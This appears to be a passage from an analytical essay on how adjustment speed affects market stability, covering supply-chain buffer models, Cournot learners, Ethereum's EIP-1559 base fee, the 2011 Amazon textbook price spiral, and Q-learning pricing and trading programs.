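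Fast price changes therefore help by clearing surpluses before they pile up. They don't make it safe for firms to change their output or orders quickly, and can make it more dangerous, since firms then react to the full size of every imbalance. The same distinction should matter for software. A program that changes how much it buys every second is closer to the overreacting firms in these models than one that updates a price every second.

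### Too little stock

Firms hold inventories for protection, although in the models discussed so far inventories have mostly caused trouble. Martin and colleagues studied this protection in a January 2026 model that leaves out prices. Each firm needs inputs from several suppliers and cannot replace any of them. Its productivity varies at random, independently of other firms' productivity. To protect itself, it orders enough inputs for κ extra periods.

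For a given size of shock, there is a critical buffer. Above it, total output fluctuates around a steady level. Below it, a large economy almost certainly collapses sooner or later, as a firm that lacks one input leaves its own customers short. For goods that spoil almost at once, Martin and colleagues derive the largest shocks that the economy can withstand:

σ = ln B / (2√ln K)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks to the logarithm of productivity, K is the number of inputs each firm needs, and B is the stock left after spoilage, as a multiple of one period's needs. A larger K makes the economy more fragile because a firm can produce no more than its worst supplier allows, and the worst of many random setbacks is likely to be large. With six inputs and B = 2, the limit on σ is 0.26, which corresponds to a typical setback of about 23%. To withstand shocks twice as large, firms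 would need B = 4.

An economy just past the limit can look healthy for a long time. Collapse takes about 10 periods if the shocks are 10% too large, and about 100 if they are 1% too large.

The model only amplifies firm-level shocks. Without them, small deviations from equilibrium die out even when the buffer is below the critical level. The shocks can also be large. In the main simulations, with longer-lasting goods and κ = 2.6, the critical σ was about 0.78, which means that a firm's productivity routinely halves or doubles.

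A large buffer that protects an economy from shocks when firms adjust slowly can cause cycles without a shock when they adjust quickly. A firm with κ = 2.6 that raises its production target by 1% also has to enlarge its stock, so in the main simulations' setting its orders jump by 2.9%. If firms close a tenth of the gap between their old and new production targets each period, deviations can start to grow during surpluses once κ exceeds 5. If they close half the gap, this limit falls to 2.6. In part of the range above the limit, simulations without shocks showed self-sustained cycles, and that part grew as firms adjusted faster.

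Fast switching between suppliers clearly helps in this model. If a firm can switch instantly between M suppliers of each input, the economy withstands shocks √M times as large, and with enough suppliers the danger disappears. But the calculation assumes that the suppliers' shocks are independent, and it leaves out the rush of orders when many customers switch to the same supplier. The shortages in Gualdi and Mandel's model suggest that such a rush could matter.

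### Two routes to large swings

In the 2024 review, Bouchaud describes two ways an economy could fluctuate much more than its shocks do: self-sustained cycles or chaos when firms overreact, and amplification of shocks when the economy is stable but close to a threshold.

Bouchaud points to the pattern of fluctuations as a way to tell whether a real economy is near a threshold or in self-sustained swings. Near a threshold, disturbances should come in avalanches, many small and a few enormous, and should leave traces over long periods. Self-sustained swings need not have either feature. The two cases may be hard to separate in practice, because Bouchaud also suggests that efforts to calm an unstable economy through regulation or learning could leave it near the threshold.

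The second route requires the economy to be near a threshold, and *May's Instability in Large Economies* (Moran and Bouchaud, 2019) offers a reason it might be. The title refers to the ecologist Robert May, who argued that large ecosystems tend to become unstable as they grow more complex. In the paper's simplest model, each firm needs one unit from each of c suppliers to make z units of its own good. If z is 5 and c is 4, firms use 80% of everything they make, and households get the rest. If z falls to 4, nothing is left for households, and no workable equilibrium exists.

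Several ordinary developments bring this limit closer. Products come to need more kinds of input, which raises c. New firms join the network and add dependencies. Firms cut back to a few cheap suppliers and can no longer replace one input with another. They also raise their profit margins, and the effects compound because every firm's price includes its suppliers' margins. With z = 5 and c = 4, no set of prices can give every firm a profit of 20% of its sales.

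Competition plays a larger role in the later papers. Bouchaud argues that it pushes firms to trim their inventories, and that each cut seems harmless until a major breakdown, after which regulators or managers restore some slack. Martin and colleagues make the same argument about their critical buffer, though their model doesn't include the cost of holding inventory. The argument is plausible, but competition also has an opposing effect because it holds down profit margins, and in the 2019 model lower margins move the economy away from the limit.

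None of these pressures acts on speed directly. The 2019 model is static, and past its limit no equilibrium exists. Past the 2014 threshold, an equilibrium still exists but firms can no longer reach it. The model of Dessertaine and colleagues connects the two, because the range of workable speeds shrinks as productivity falls towards the limit. Firms in a leaner economy would then have less room to react quickly.

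### What the data can support

The best numerical evidence for the second route concerns prices. When one firm raises its price, its customers' costs go up, and some of them raise their prices too. Bouchaud cites a study in which Laura Leal, Haaris Mateen, Makoto Nirei and José Scheinkman estimated from price data for several countries that each increase set off between 0.88 and 0.95 further increases on average. In the simplest model of such chains, one increase leads to an average total of about 8 to 20, including the first, and if the figure were 1, the average total would be infinite. This puts price-setting fairly near a threshold, but Bouchaud says nobody knows why the figure is so high, and it doesn't show that production is also near a threshold.

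Martin and colleagues cite a study of French firms during the Covid-19 disruption, which found that those with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output. But the pandemic was a huge outside shock, so the study can't show whether an economy with such thin buffers would also magnify small shocks.

Moran and Bouchaud see the sizes of firms as a further sign that real economies are near a threshold. Real economies have a few giants and very many small firms, in roughly the proportions that their model produces near its threshold. But competition for customers alone produces almost the same proportions in the stable range of Gualdi and Mandel's model, so we can't use this pattern to judge whether an economy is near a threshold.

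Bouchaud concedes there are "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence" for the near-threshold account. The case for self-sustained cycles in production is no stronger, because it rests on simulations that nobody has fitted to a real economy.

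## Learning rules with a step size: competing producers and Ethereum's base fee

The speeds in the production models are guesses about how managers behave, but the designer of a learning program sets its speed directly, often as a single number in the code called the step size. For some simple learning rules, researchers have worked out how large the step size can be before a market becomes unstable. Since 2021, an automatic rule with a published step size has been setting a real price, Ethereum's base fee, several times a minute.

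### More competitors, lower thresholds

The first result of this kind came long before the software. In a Cournot market, several producers sell the same good. Each chooses how much to make, and the price depends on the total. The cobweb farmers took the price as given, but these producers know that their own output lowers it.

Suppose that in every period, each producer makes a best response, meaning it chooses the output that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their last output. R. D. Theocharis showed in 1960 that if the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, two such producers reach equilibrium, three oscillate without end, and four or more move further and further from equilibrium. According to *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), Tord Palander had found much the same earlier.

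If price falls linearly with total output, a producer's best output falls by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals make. If all n producers exceed their equilibrium output by x, each responds to its rivals' combined excess of (n − 1)x by producing (n − 1)x/2 less than its equilibrium output in the next period. This is the same dynamic as in the cobweb market, with k = (n − 1)/2. Each period multiplies the deviation by −0.5 with two producers, −1 with three and −1.5 with four.

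Franklin Fisher replied in 1961 that slower adjustment can restore stability. If each of n producers closes only a fraction γ of the gap each period, the cobweb threshold for γ, 2/(1 + k), becomes 4/(n + 1). That is 1 for three producers, 0.36 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. How slowly producers must adjust therefore depends on the number of rivals, which a producer may not know.

Liu and colleagues proved that when output can't fall below zero, simultaneous best responses end either at equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, even when producers have different costs. Four identical producers who start slightly off equilibrium end up alternating between all producing nothing and each producing a monopolist's output. But if producers take turns to update, they reach equilibrium however many there are, because each one sees what the last one did before it moves. Theocharis's instability therefore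 requires producers to move simultaneously and in large steps.

### Producers that follow the gradient

A producer has to know the demand curve to find its best response. A gradient learner, which follows a rule called gradient ascent, needs only the slope of its profit, or how much it would gain by making slightly more. It changes its output by η times that slope.

Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, studied n identical producers who all follow this rule. Buyers always spend a total of 1 on the good, so the price is 1 divided by total output. Each unit costs α to make. If the producers all start at the same output x, they stay identical, and one equation describes them all:

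next x = x + η[(n − 1)/(n²x) − α].

The first term in the brackets is the extra revenue from producing slightly more, and α is the extra cost. The two are equal at the equilibrium, x = (n − 1)/(n²α).

The point at which this equilibrium loses stability can be worked out from the equation. Each update multiplies a small deviation by

1 − ηα²n²/(n − 1),

which reaches −1 at η = 2(n − 1)/(n²α²). Beyond that, deviations grow. With two producers, α = 1 and η = 0.6, for example, each producer's output settles into a cycle between 0.18 and 0.42, when the equilibrium is 0.25. The price alternates between about 2.8 and 1.2. Each producer earns an average of 0.20 a period instead of 0.25, so the rule that chases profit ends up reducing it by a fifth. The equation contains no outside shocks, so the cycle is endogenous.

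At still larger steps the swings can become chaotic. Cheung and colleagues' theorem guarantees chaos from

η = 3(n − 1)/(n²α²).

The paper uses a definition of chaos by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. It requires the market to have cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. In practice, nobody could predict such a path for long, because even a tiny error in measuring the starting point would eventually ruin the forecast. The definition doesn't require most starting points to behave this way, though the paper's simulations do show irregular paths.

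The table gives the thresholds for α = 1. The last column comes from the theorem, and the other two are calculated from the same profit function.

| Producers | One learner, rivals' output fixed: stability lost at η = | All learn: stability lost at η = | All learn: chaos guaranteed from η = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

A step of 0.1 is safe among ten producers but five times too large among a hundred. A designer could easily miss this, because in a test against 99 rivals with fixed output, the program would settle down at any step below 0.99. The trouble starts when the rivals run the same program, because all hundred then raise output together, and the price falls about a hundred times as far as each program's calculation accounts for.

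The theorem covers every step size above the threshold, but the detailed proof is only for two producers and step sizes from 0.75 up to 1. At 1 and above, the rule can push output to zero or below, where the equation no longer makes sense. For a hundred producers, rescaling the equation gives a corresponding range of step sizes of about 0.030 to 0.040.

Cheung and colleagues also stress that chaos occurs at vanishingly small steps when there are many producers. These steps are small in absolute terms, but each producer's output also shrinks as the number of producers grows, so the steps can still be large relative to output. With a hundred producers, equilibrium output is only 0.0099 each. At η = 0.02, a producer that is 10% above equilibrium cuts its output by 18% of the equilibrium level. A program that scaled its step to its own output would avoid some of the danger.

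The problem doesn't seem to require identical producers. When Cheung and colleagues simulated 10,000 producers with widely different costs and random starting outputs, total output still swung irregularly with η = 0.0005. In calculations with other demand curves, they found that chaos was more likely when buyers responded less to price.

### Rules that converge, and what they need

Cheung and colleagues also propose a rule without a step size, which they call proportional response. Each producer spends on making a good whatever it earned from that good in the last period, and scales its spending down if the total exceeds its budget. They prove that spending converges to a market equilibrium from any start in which every producer spends something on every good. With a single good and ample budgets, convergence takes one period, because buyers spend 1, so the producers together earn 1 and then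 spend 1.

Proportional response reaches the equilibrium for price-takers, in which revenue only just covers costs. Gradient ascent is meant to reach the Nash equilibrium, in which no producer can gain by changing its output alone. In the single-good market with n producers, each producer's profit at the Nash equilibrium is 1/n². By adopting proportional response, each producer would therefore give up 0.25 in a market of two, but only 0.0001 in a market of a hundred. This makes the rule suited to markets in which every producer is small. In a market of two, each would have a strong reason to switch to a greedier rule.

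The proof also assumes that buyers spend a fixed amount on each good. If 1% more output instead lowered the price by 2.5%, revenue would fall by about 1.5%. Producers would then cut their next output to 1.5% below equilibrium, and the deviation would grow. By this calculation, the rule becomes unstable in a single-good market once 1% more output lowers the price by more than 2%.

A more general guarantee holds for no-regret learning rules. A program's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned with the best fixed output. Its rule is called no-regret if the average regret per period shrinks to zero over time. Shi and Zhang (2019) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games* that when every producer uses a no-regret rule, their outputs converge to the Nash equilibrium, even if each uses a different one.

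The result for no-regret learners requires that the price fall at a constant or increasing rate as total output rises, until it reaches zero, and that the cost of an extra unit not fall as a producer expands. Theocharis's straight-line market meets both conditions, so a hundred no-regret learners can settle in a market where four best-responders cannot. The market of Cheung and colleagues fails the first condition because its price falls steeply at first and then levels off. Their gradient rule also keeps the step size η constant. Gradient rules usually need a shrinking step to guarantee no regret, and a step that keeps shrinking eventually drops below any fixed threshold.

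But a shrinking step makes a program slower to respond when demand or costs change, so a designer in a changing market has a good reason to keep the step constant. Cheung and colleagues add that a shrinking step would require all the producers to follow a common clock.

Shi and Zhang's convergence result also allows rare disruptions. They prove convergence "in measure", meaning the share of periods with a noticeable deviation goes to zero. They explain that they need this weaker notion because a no-regret program can still shut down production in periods M, M², M³ and so on. With M = 10, that would be six shutdowns in a million periods, too few to affect average regret. If many producers did this, the market would still converge in measure despite running out of goods six times.

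The guarantee is also weak in the early periods. If a program observes the slope of its profit, Shi and Zhang's bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as many periods. If the program observes only the profit itself, the bound shrinks with the fourth root instead, and halving it takes sixteen times as many.

Learning programs in real markets may have no information that rivals exist. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, modeled producers who see only the price and their own output. The price moves only part of the way towards its new level each period. Each producer repeatedly fits a model of the price that leaves out its competitors, and adds some random variation to its output to help it learn. The rivals' behavior still affects the fitted numbers, so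 each producer in effect computes a noisy best response to the others' past behavior.

These producers reach the same Nash equilibrium as fully informed ones if that equilibrium is stable enough under best responses. If it isn't, simulations can show persistent oscillations. Learning about the market therefore doesn't remove the problem Theocharis found, because the producers still best-respond to the past. Publishing total output made convergence much faster in the simulations.

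Even two learners can behave chaotically if they have enough options. In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013), Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer randomly generated two-player games with many moves for each player. The players gradually favored moves that had done well. Depending on the settings, play converged to a single outcome, settled into one of many stable outcomes, or became chaotic. Chaos was typical when one player's gain tended to be the other's loss and both had long memories. In the chaotic games, payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets.

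Their finding complicates the idea that slow learners are safe, since a player with a long memory learns slowly, giving less weight to each new outcome. But the games are abstract and have no price, so they can't show where a threshold would lie in a particular market. Some reinforcement learners that set prices also choose among many actions.

### An automatic price with a known speed

Ethereum is a public network that records payments and runs programs. It processes transactions in batches called blocks, one every 12 seconds. The work a transaction requires is measured in gas, and each block has a gas limit. Users pay a base fee for each unit of gas, and the network destroys this fee. They can add a tip to get their transaction into a block sooner.

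Since August 2021, a fixed formula known as EIP-1559 has set the base fee after every block:

next fee = fee × [1 + d(g − T)/T].

Here g is the gas that the last block used, T is the target and d is the step size, which Ethereum's developers set at 1/8. A block can use at most twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. The rule responds to feedback at a speed that people chose, but it doesn't learn in the sense of improving with experience. Every fee and block is on public record.

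Its stability threshold depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which gas use falls when the fee rises by 1%. Suppose the fee is 1% too high. The next block then uses ε% less gas than the target, and the rule lowers the fee by dε%. Each block therefore multiplies a small deviation by

1 − dε,

and the equilibrium is stable only if dε is below 2. With d = 1/8, the elasticity has to be below 16. The fee returns to equilibrium fastest at an elasticity of 8, and above that it overshoots.

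Most goods have elasticities nearer 1 than 16, but demand for a block can be very elastic if many users are willing to pay nearly the same amount. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 3,000 equal transactions arrive for each block, and the most that users will pay ranges evenly from 200 to 230. The target is 500 transactions, so the equilibrium fee is 225. If the fee rises by 1%, to 227.25, it prices out 225 of those 500 transactions. That is an elasticity of 45, nearly three times the limit of 16, and in the paper's simulation the blocks alternate endlessly between full and empty.

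For evenly spread values like these, the elasticity is the equilibrium fee divided by the gap between that fee and the maximum anyone will pay. The fee is therefore stable only if this maximum is at least 6.25% above the equilibrium fee. Heavier demand makes this condition harder to meet because it pushes the equilibrium fee closer to the maximum.

Leonardos and colleagues proved that a small enough step size d brings the fee to equilibrium from any starting point, provided the spread of users' values stays fixed and there are just enough users to fill a block. How small d must be depends on the spread. They also proved that for any d, however small, some spread of values makes the fee chaotic. When d is small, this happens only if users' values are nearly identical.

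If demand is steady, even a chaotic fee stays within a fraction d (12.5%) of the equilibrium fee after an initial period, so the market looks fairly calm from the price alone. The instability appears mainly in the quantity, because a fee slightly too low fills the block and a fee slightly too high empties it.

### What the block data show

This is roughly what happened when the rule went live. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined data from its first weeks. In one stretch of 450 blocks with fairly steady demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of Ethereum's currency unit), while block sizes kept swinging between empty and full.

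The same step size was too small for a sudden rush. On August 14, 2021, the average price that users offered jumped from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee would need about 30 full blocks in a row, or more than six minutes, to rise by as much. Meanwhile, users competed through tips, and one block earned its producer more than 20 times the usual reward from fees alone. Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed varying d so that it is low when demand is steady and rises during a rush. In simulations based on the recorded data, this reduced the swings in block size and made the base fee follow the rushes more quickly.

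The swings between full and empty blocks could have been a response to outside shocks rather than a sign of an unstable equilibrium. In 2021 the time between blocks was random, averaging about 13 seconds, so some blocks had far more waiting transactions to draw on than others. Even a stable rule would produce uneven blocks under those conditions.

Simulations by Leonardos and colleagues suggest that a backlog of waiting transactions can also make blocks alternate between full and empty. They ran 720 simulated markets with random demand and random block times, and counted how often this alternation was almost perfect. It almost never was when the network discarded every transaction that could not pay the current fee, but it often was when the network kept some of them waiting. By the formula above, the elasticity of new demand in these markets was only about 1 to 3 at its starting level, far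 below 16. But a small drop in the fee can make many waiting transactions affordable at once, so demand for the next block is much more elastic than demand from new arrivals. Unsold stock had a similar effect in the production models, where it also turned moderate adjustments into large swings.

In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers later examined whether the rule meets its main goal, an average block size equal to the target. They first simulated users whose values were within a few percent of one another. The fee converged when d was below about 0.08 and was chaotic in a narrow band just above that. Between about 0.1 and 0.3, which includes Ethereum's 0.125, it alternated between two values. At most higher settings it was chaotic again.

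Yet the average hardly suffered. They proved that, whatever the pattern of demand, long-run average use lies between T and

2T / [1 − ln(1 + d)/ln(1 − d)],

which is 6.3% above the target when d = 1/8. Blocks exceed the target because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or 0.984. The fee is then 1.6% lower even though average use was exactly on target, and the lower fee attracts more users. If the rule instead multiplied the fee by 1.125 after a full block and divided it by 1.125 after an empty one, with steps in proportion for blocks in between, average use would equal the target exactly.

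On the actual network, blocks averaged 2.9% above target until September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it produces blocks. The change made the time between blocks constant, and the excess fell to 2.0%. Because the excess is about d/2 times the average squared deviation from the target, the typical deviation was roughly 68% of the target before the change and 57% after it. The deviation would also be about 57% if every block size from empty to full were equally likely.

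Blocks remained very uneven after their timing became regular, so random timing can't have been the only cause. The evidence doesn't support the 2022 paper's stronger claim that the fee is chaotic under almost all realistic conditions. Random demand also makes blocks uneven, and the proof shows only that some patterns of demand produce chaos.

### Is demand elastic enough today?

The rule still has the same step size. *More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu, Leonardos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the target was 30 million units of gas per block and the limit was 60 million. The elasticity threshold is therefore still 16, and recent estimates are far from it.

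Wu and colleagues compared the five weeks before and after two increases in Ethereum's capacity. After the first, in February 2025, the fee fell by 88% and gas use rose by about 20%, an elasticity of 0.09. After the second, in July 2025, the elasticity was 0.25. If demand were this unresponsive from one block to the next, the rule would close only 1% to 3% of any gap per block and would never overshoot.

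Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, found an even lower figure of 0.006 from hourly data for 2025. But they held the number of transactions constant to see whether users used less gas in each transaction, so their estimate leaves out people who respond to a high fee by waiting.

Users' delaying of transactions matters most for stability. Suppose a 1% rise in the fee leads a fifth of users to wait a minute. The elasticity for the next block is then 20, which is past the threshold, even though nearly all of those users still transact within the hour and monthly demand hardly changes. None of these studies measured the response from one block to the next, so we can't tell from them whether the equilibrium is stable. A direct test would need small random changes to the fee, or a record of which waiting transactions each change made affordable.

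Ethereum's planned Glamsterdam upgrade would raise the gas limit to 200 million and count newly stored permanent data separately from other work. It would keep a single fee and the step of 1/8, and the fee would respond to whichever count is higher. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on December 15, 2026, but have not chosen a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

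Another proposal would set separate fees for computation, data transmission and permanent storage, using an exponential formula like the one that meets the target exactly on average. That formula also becomes unstable if demand is too elastic. The proposed settings for the storage fee adjust it about twice as strongly as today's settings, which by the same calculation lowers the highest safe elasticity from 16 to about 8.5. Wu and colleagues estimate that storage is also the resource whose use responds most to price, with an elasticity of 0.34 over several weeks.

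## Pricing algorithms and reinforcement-learning speculators

Ethereum's fee rule reacts to how much gas buyers use, while many online sellers run programs that react to rivals' prices. In 2011, two simple programs of this kind raised the price of a biology textbook to almost $24 million.

### The $23.7 million book

Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* was out of print when a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a copy on Amazon. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's blog, quoted in Using Data's *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering the new copies. Eisen worked out their pricing rules, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times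 profnath's.

Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and they doubled roughly every three days. The table applies the two rules to the starting price of $1,730,045.91.

| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.730 | 2.198 |
| 1 | 2.194 | 2.788 |
| 2 | 2.783 | 3.537 |
| 3 | 3.531 | 4.486 |
| 10 | 18.652 | 23.699 |

These figures closely match the recorded prices. Solon (2011) reports a price of $3,536,674.57, which is within a dollar of bordeebook's price after two rounds, although Solon attributes it to profnath. The peak of $23,698,655.93 is within $35 of bordeebook's price after ten rounds. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price peaked on April 18, when profnath noticed and intervened. If the new copies had started at the price of the cheapest used one, their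 price would have taken about 45 rounds to reach $1.7 million, so the programs may have run unchecked for more than a month.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* relays Eisen's explanation that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, while bordeebook presumably had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. But neither rule depended on what the book cost or what anyone would pay for it.

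The sellers' pricing rules drove prices up without an external shock. As in the simple positive-feedback market, slower adjustment would have slowed the rise but not stopped it. Suppose both sellers had updated at the same time and closed only a tenth of the gap to their target prices (γ = 0.1). With a gain of √1.268, or 1.126, prices would have risen by 1.3% a day and doubled in about 55 days. If the product of the sellers' multipliers had been below 1, prices would have drifted towards zero.

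### Why fast repricing is often harmless

Sellers who take account of their buyers have a much lower gain. Suppose two sellers produce at no cost, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Each then earns the most by charging 0.5 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If both charge 10% more than the equilibrium price, the best next price for each is only 2.5% above equilibrium. The gain is +0.25, so each update multiplies the shared deviation by 1 − 0.75γ, which shrinks it even if both sellers adjust fully (γ = 1).

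More sellers don't change this if each one's sales depend on its rivals' average price. When producers instead best-respond to one another's output, the gain was −(n − 1)/2, which grows in magnitude with every new rival and eventually makes fast adjustment dangerous. Price-setters tend to follow each other up and down, so they rarely overshoot, but their prices run away if the gain exceeds 1, as it did for the book.

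### Learning by trial and error

Most research on pricing programs that learn uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each state. The state is whatever the program remembers, such as the last price that each seller charged. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. It then updates the estimate for the price it has just used:

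new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight on future profit. A program with α = 0.1 raises its estimate from 10 to 10.4 when the latest result implies a value of 14.

The program switches completely to another price as soon as that price has the highest estimate, so a small α can delay the switch but doesn't make the price change any smaller.

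Ordinary sellers can already buy self-learning pricing software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) cites Calzolari and Hanspach's finding that 27% of companies offering repricing software say their algorithms are self-learning, though those algorithms may not use Q-learning.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning sellers could settle on stable high prices without being told to cooperate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the same market, in which each unit costs 1 and the demand formula implies a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. When one trained seller cuts its price, the other cuts too, and then both return to the high price. The market is stable because it recovers from a disturbance, but buyers pay too much.

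Timo Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, and some pairs settled into cycles in which they undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price. These cycles are endogenous, since they continue after the sellers stop exploring. The sellers have learned to undercut while the price is high and to raise it once it is low, so the cycles aren't caused by overshooting. On average, the sellers earn more than they would under competition.

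Both results required long training. Conjeaud and colleagues give each program a million updates, which would take 114 years at one update per hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

### Learning rate and timing

In many of these experiments, the algorithms gradually stop exploring, and critics such as Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin blame this for the high prices. A seller in a changing market has good reason to keep exploring, so *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) holds both the learning rate and the exploration rate constant. Its two sellers choose between a high and a low price each period and remember only the previous period. Each seller has 16 possible rules for responding to that period,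 which makes 256 pairs of rules.

These sellers never settle permanently on one rule, but keep moving between cooperative rules, which support high prices, and uncooperative ones. Meylahn and Schäfer predict which kind will dominate from the gaps between the estimates for the two prices. A rule lasts longer when the gap is large, because chance is then less likely to change which estimate is higher. Their predictions scored 0.85 to 0.95 against the simulations, where 1 is a perfect match.

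A higher learning rate should make the switches more frequent. If random variation in profit has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from one update to the next, it makes an estimate vary by

σ√(α/(2 − α)).

That is 0.23σ when α = 0.1 and 0.07σ when α = 0.01. The effect is gradual, with no threshold at which stability disappears. The switches also depend on exploration. They look more like a market amplifying its own noise than an equilibrium that has become unstable.

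Conjeaud and colleagues varied the timing of updates instead. In their simplest experiment, sellers with no memory of past prices alternate between phases of high and low prices when they update together. To see why, suppose each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Both sellers start at the low price, estimating that it earns 4 and that the high price earns 2. Since they earn only 1, their estimate for the low price keeps falling, while their estimate for the high price stays at 2 because they aren't using it. If the sellers ignore future profit and α = 0.1, the estimate for the low price drops below 2 after 11 updates. Both then switch to the high price together and start earning 3. The high phase ends when one of them happens to try the low price, finds that it earns more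 and keeps using it.

With slower learning (α = 0.01), the low phase would last 110 updates instead of 11, but the price jump at the end would be the same size.

Independent timing stops the alternation. If one seller switches to the high price while the other stays low, the first earns nothing and soon switches back. Conjeaud and colleagues had sellers update together 100,000 times and then made their timing independent. The high-price phases disappeared, and the sellers charged the low price most of the time. In a larger experiment with 20 possible prices, independent timing brought profits close to the competitive level, except when sellers explored so often that they charged high prices by chance.

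Staggering updates had less effect on programs with memory when they could see a rival's current price, because these programs kept prices high whatever their timing. When they knew only the rival's average price since their own last update, cooperation largely depended on updating at the same time. Staggering would have made no difference in the case of the Amazon book, because its sellers already took turns changing their prices.

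### Sellers who choose their speed

Competing firms choose to reprice at different frequencies. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documents that some online retailers have technology that lets them change prices more often and respond automatically to rivals. The paper's 2021 version reports that, in hourly data from five large retailers, each firm reprices at regular intervals but the intervals differ between firms.

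A faster seller has an advantage because it can undercut a slower one and keep the lower price until the rival's next update. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes this as a threat that slower rivals have to take into account. But the slower seller can gain too. In the two-seller market above, both charge 0.67 if they choose prices at the same time. If one seller instead reprices rarely and knows that the other will always respond, it raises its price to 0.71, because the fast seller will follow part of the way, to 0.68. The slow seller then earns 0.4% more than before, and the fast one earns 3.6% more. Buyers pay more to both, without any agreement between the sellers. Brown and MacKay likewise find, in a more general model, that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete.

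In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), sellers choose a learning rate instead of an update interval. Their two programs are gradient learners that start with mostly high prices and gradually shift to low ones, because a low price earns more whatever the rival does. Both sellers earn more while prices stay high, so each must decide how fast its program should make this shift.

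How fast a seller wants its pricing program to learn depends on whether charging the low price adds more profit against a high-priced rival or a low-priced one. In the numerical example, it adds 1 if the rival is charging the high price and 2 if the rival is already charging the low one. A program that learns fast therefore makes its rival's program drop its price faster. If both programs start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and have a learning rate of 1, they reach the low price after about 1.2 units of time. A seller facing such a rival does best with a slightly lower rate, about 0.91. If charging the low price instead adds more profit against a high-priced rival, each seller wants its program to learn as fast as possible.

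Prices in this market reach the competitive level at any learning rate, but this is weak evidence that fast learning is safe. The low price is always better, so the programs only move down and have no intermediate equilibrium to overshoot. The model does show that sellers choose their speed for profit, whether they race to be fast or choose to be slow, and not to keep the market stable.

### Speculators who learn to hold back

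Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied Q-learning to trading in a simulated financial market. A new asset trades in each period. A few speculators, all Q-learning programs, see its value and the previous period's value and price, then choose how much to trade. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and other investors buy more when the price is low, without following the news. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, trying to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding inventory.

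Speculators face much the same conflict as producers who share a market. Suppose the asset is worth 10 more than people expect, and the price rises in proportion to the speculators' purchases. Two competing speculators would together push the price up by 6.67. A cartel would stop at 5 and earn 12.5% more in total. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less than competitors would, and so earned some of this extra profit.

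When there was little random trading, prices showed whether one of the trading programs had traded too much. After a large price move, all the programs traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit, then returned to smaller trades. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial intelligence". An unlucky burst of random trading can also set off the aggressive phase, and the programs' response then amplifies the noise.

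When there was a lot of random trading by noise traders, a bias in how the programs learned made them hold back from large trades. A large purchase loses money if noise traders buy at the same moment and drive up the price. After a bad loss, the program lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and rarely tries them again, so it seldom discovers when the estimate is too low. It corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps making that trade. Dou and colleagues call this bias "artificial stupidity". Every program makes the same error of undervaluing large trades.

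Neither mechanism produced a crash. Prices reflected the asset's value less accurately, and the market became less liquid, so a trade of a given size moved the price more. Collusion persisted across a broad range of learning rates but weakened as the number of speculators grew.

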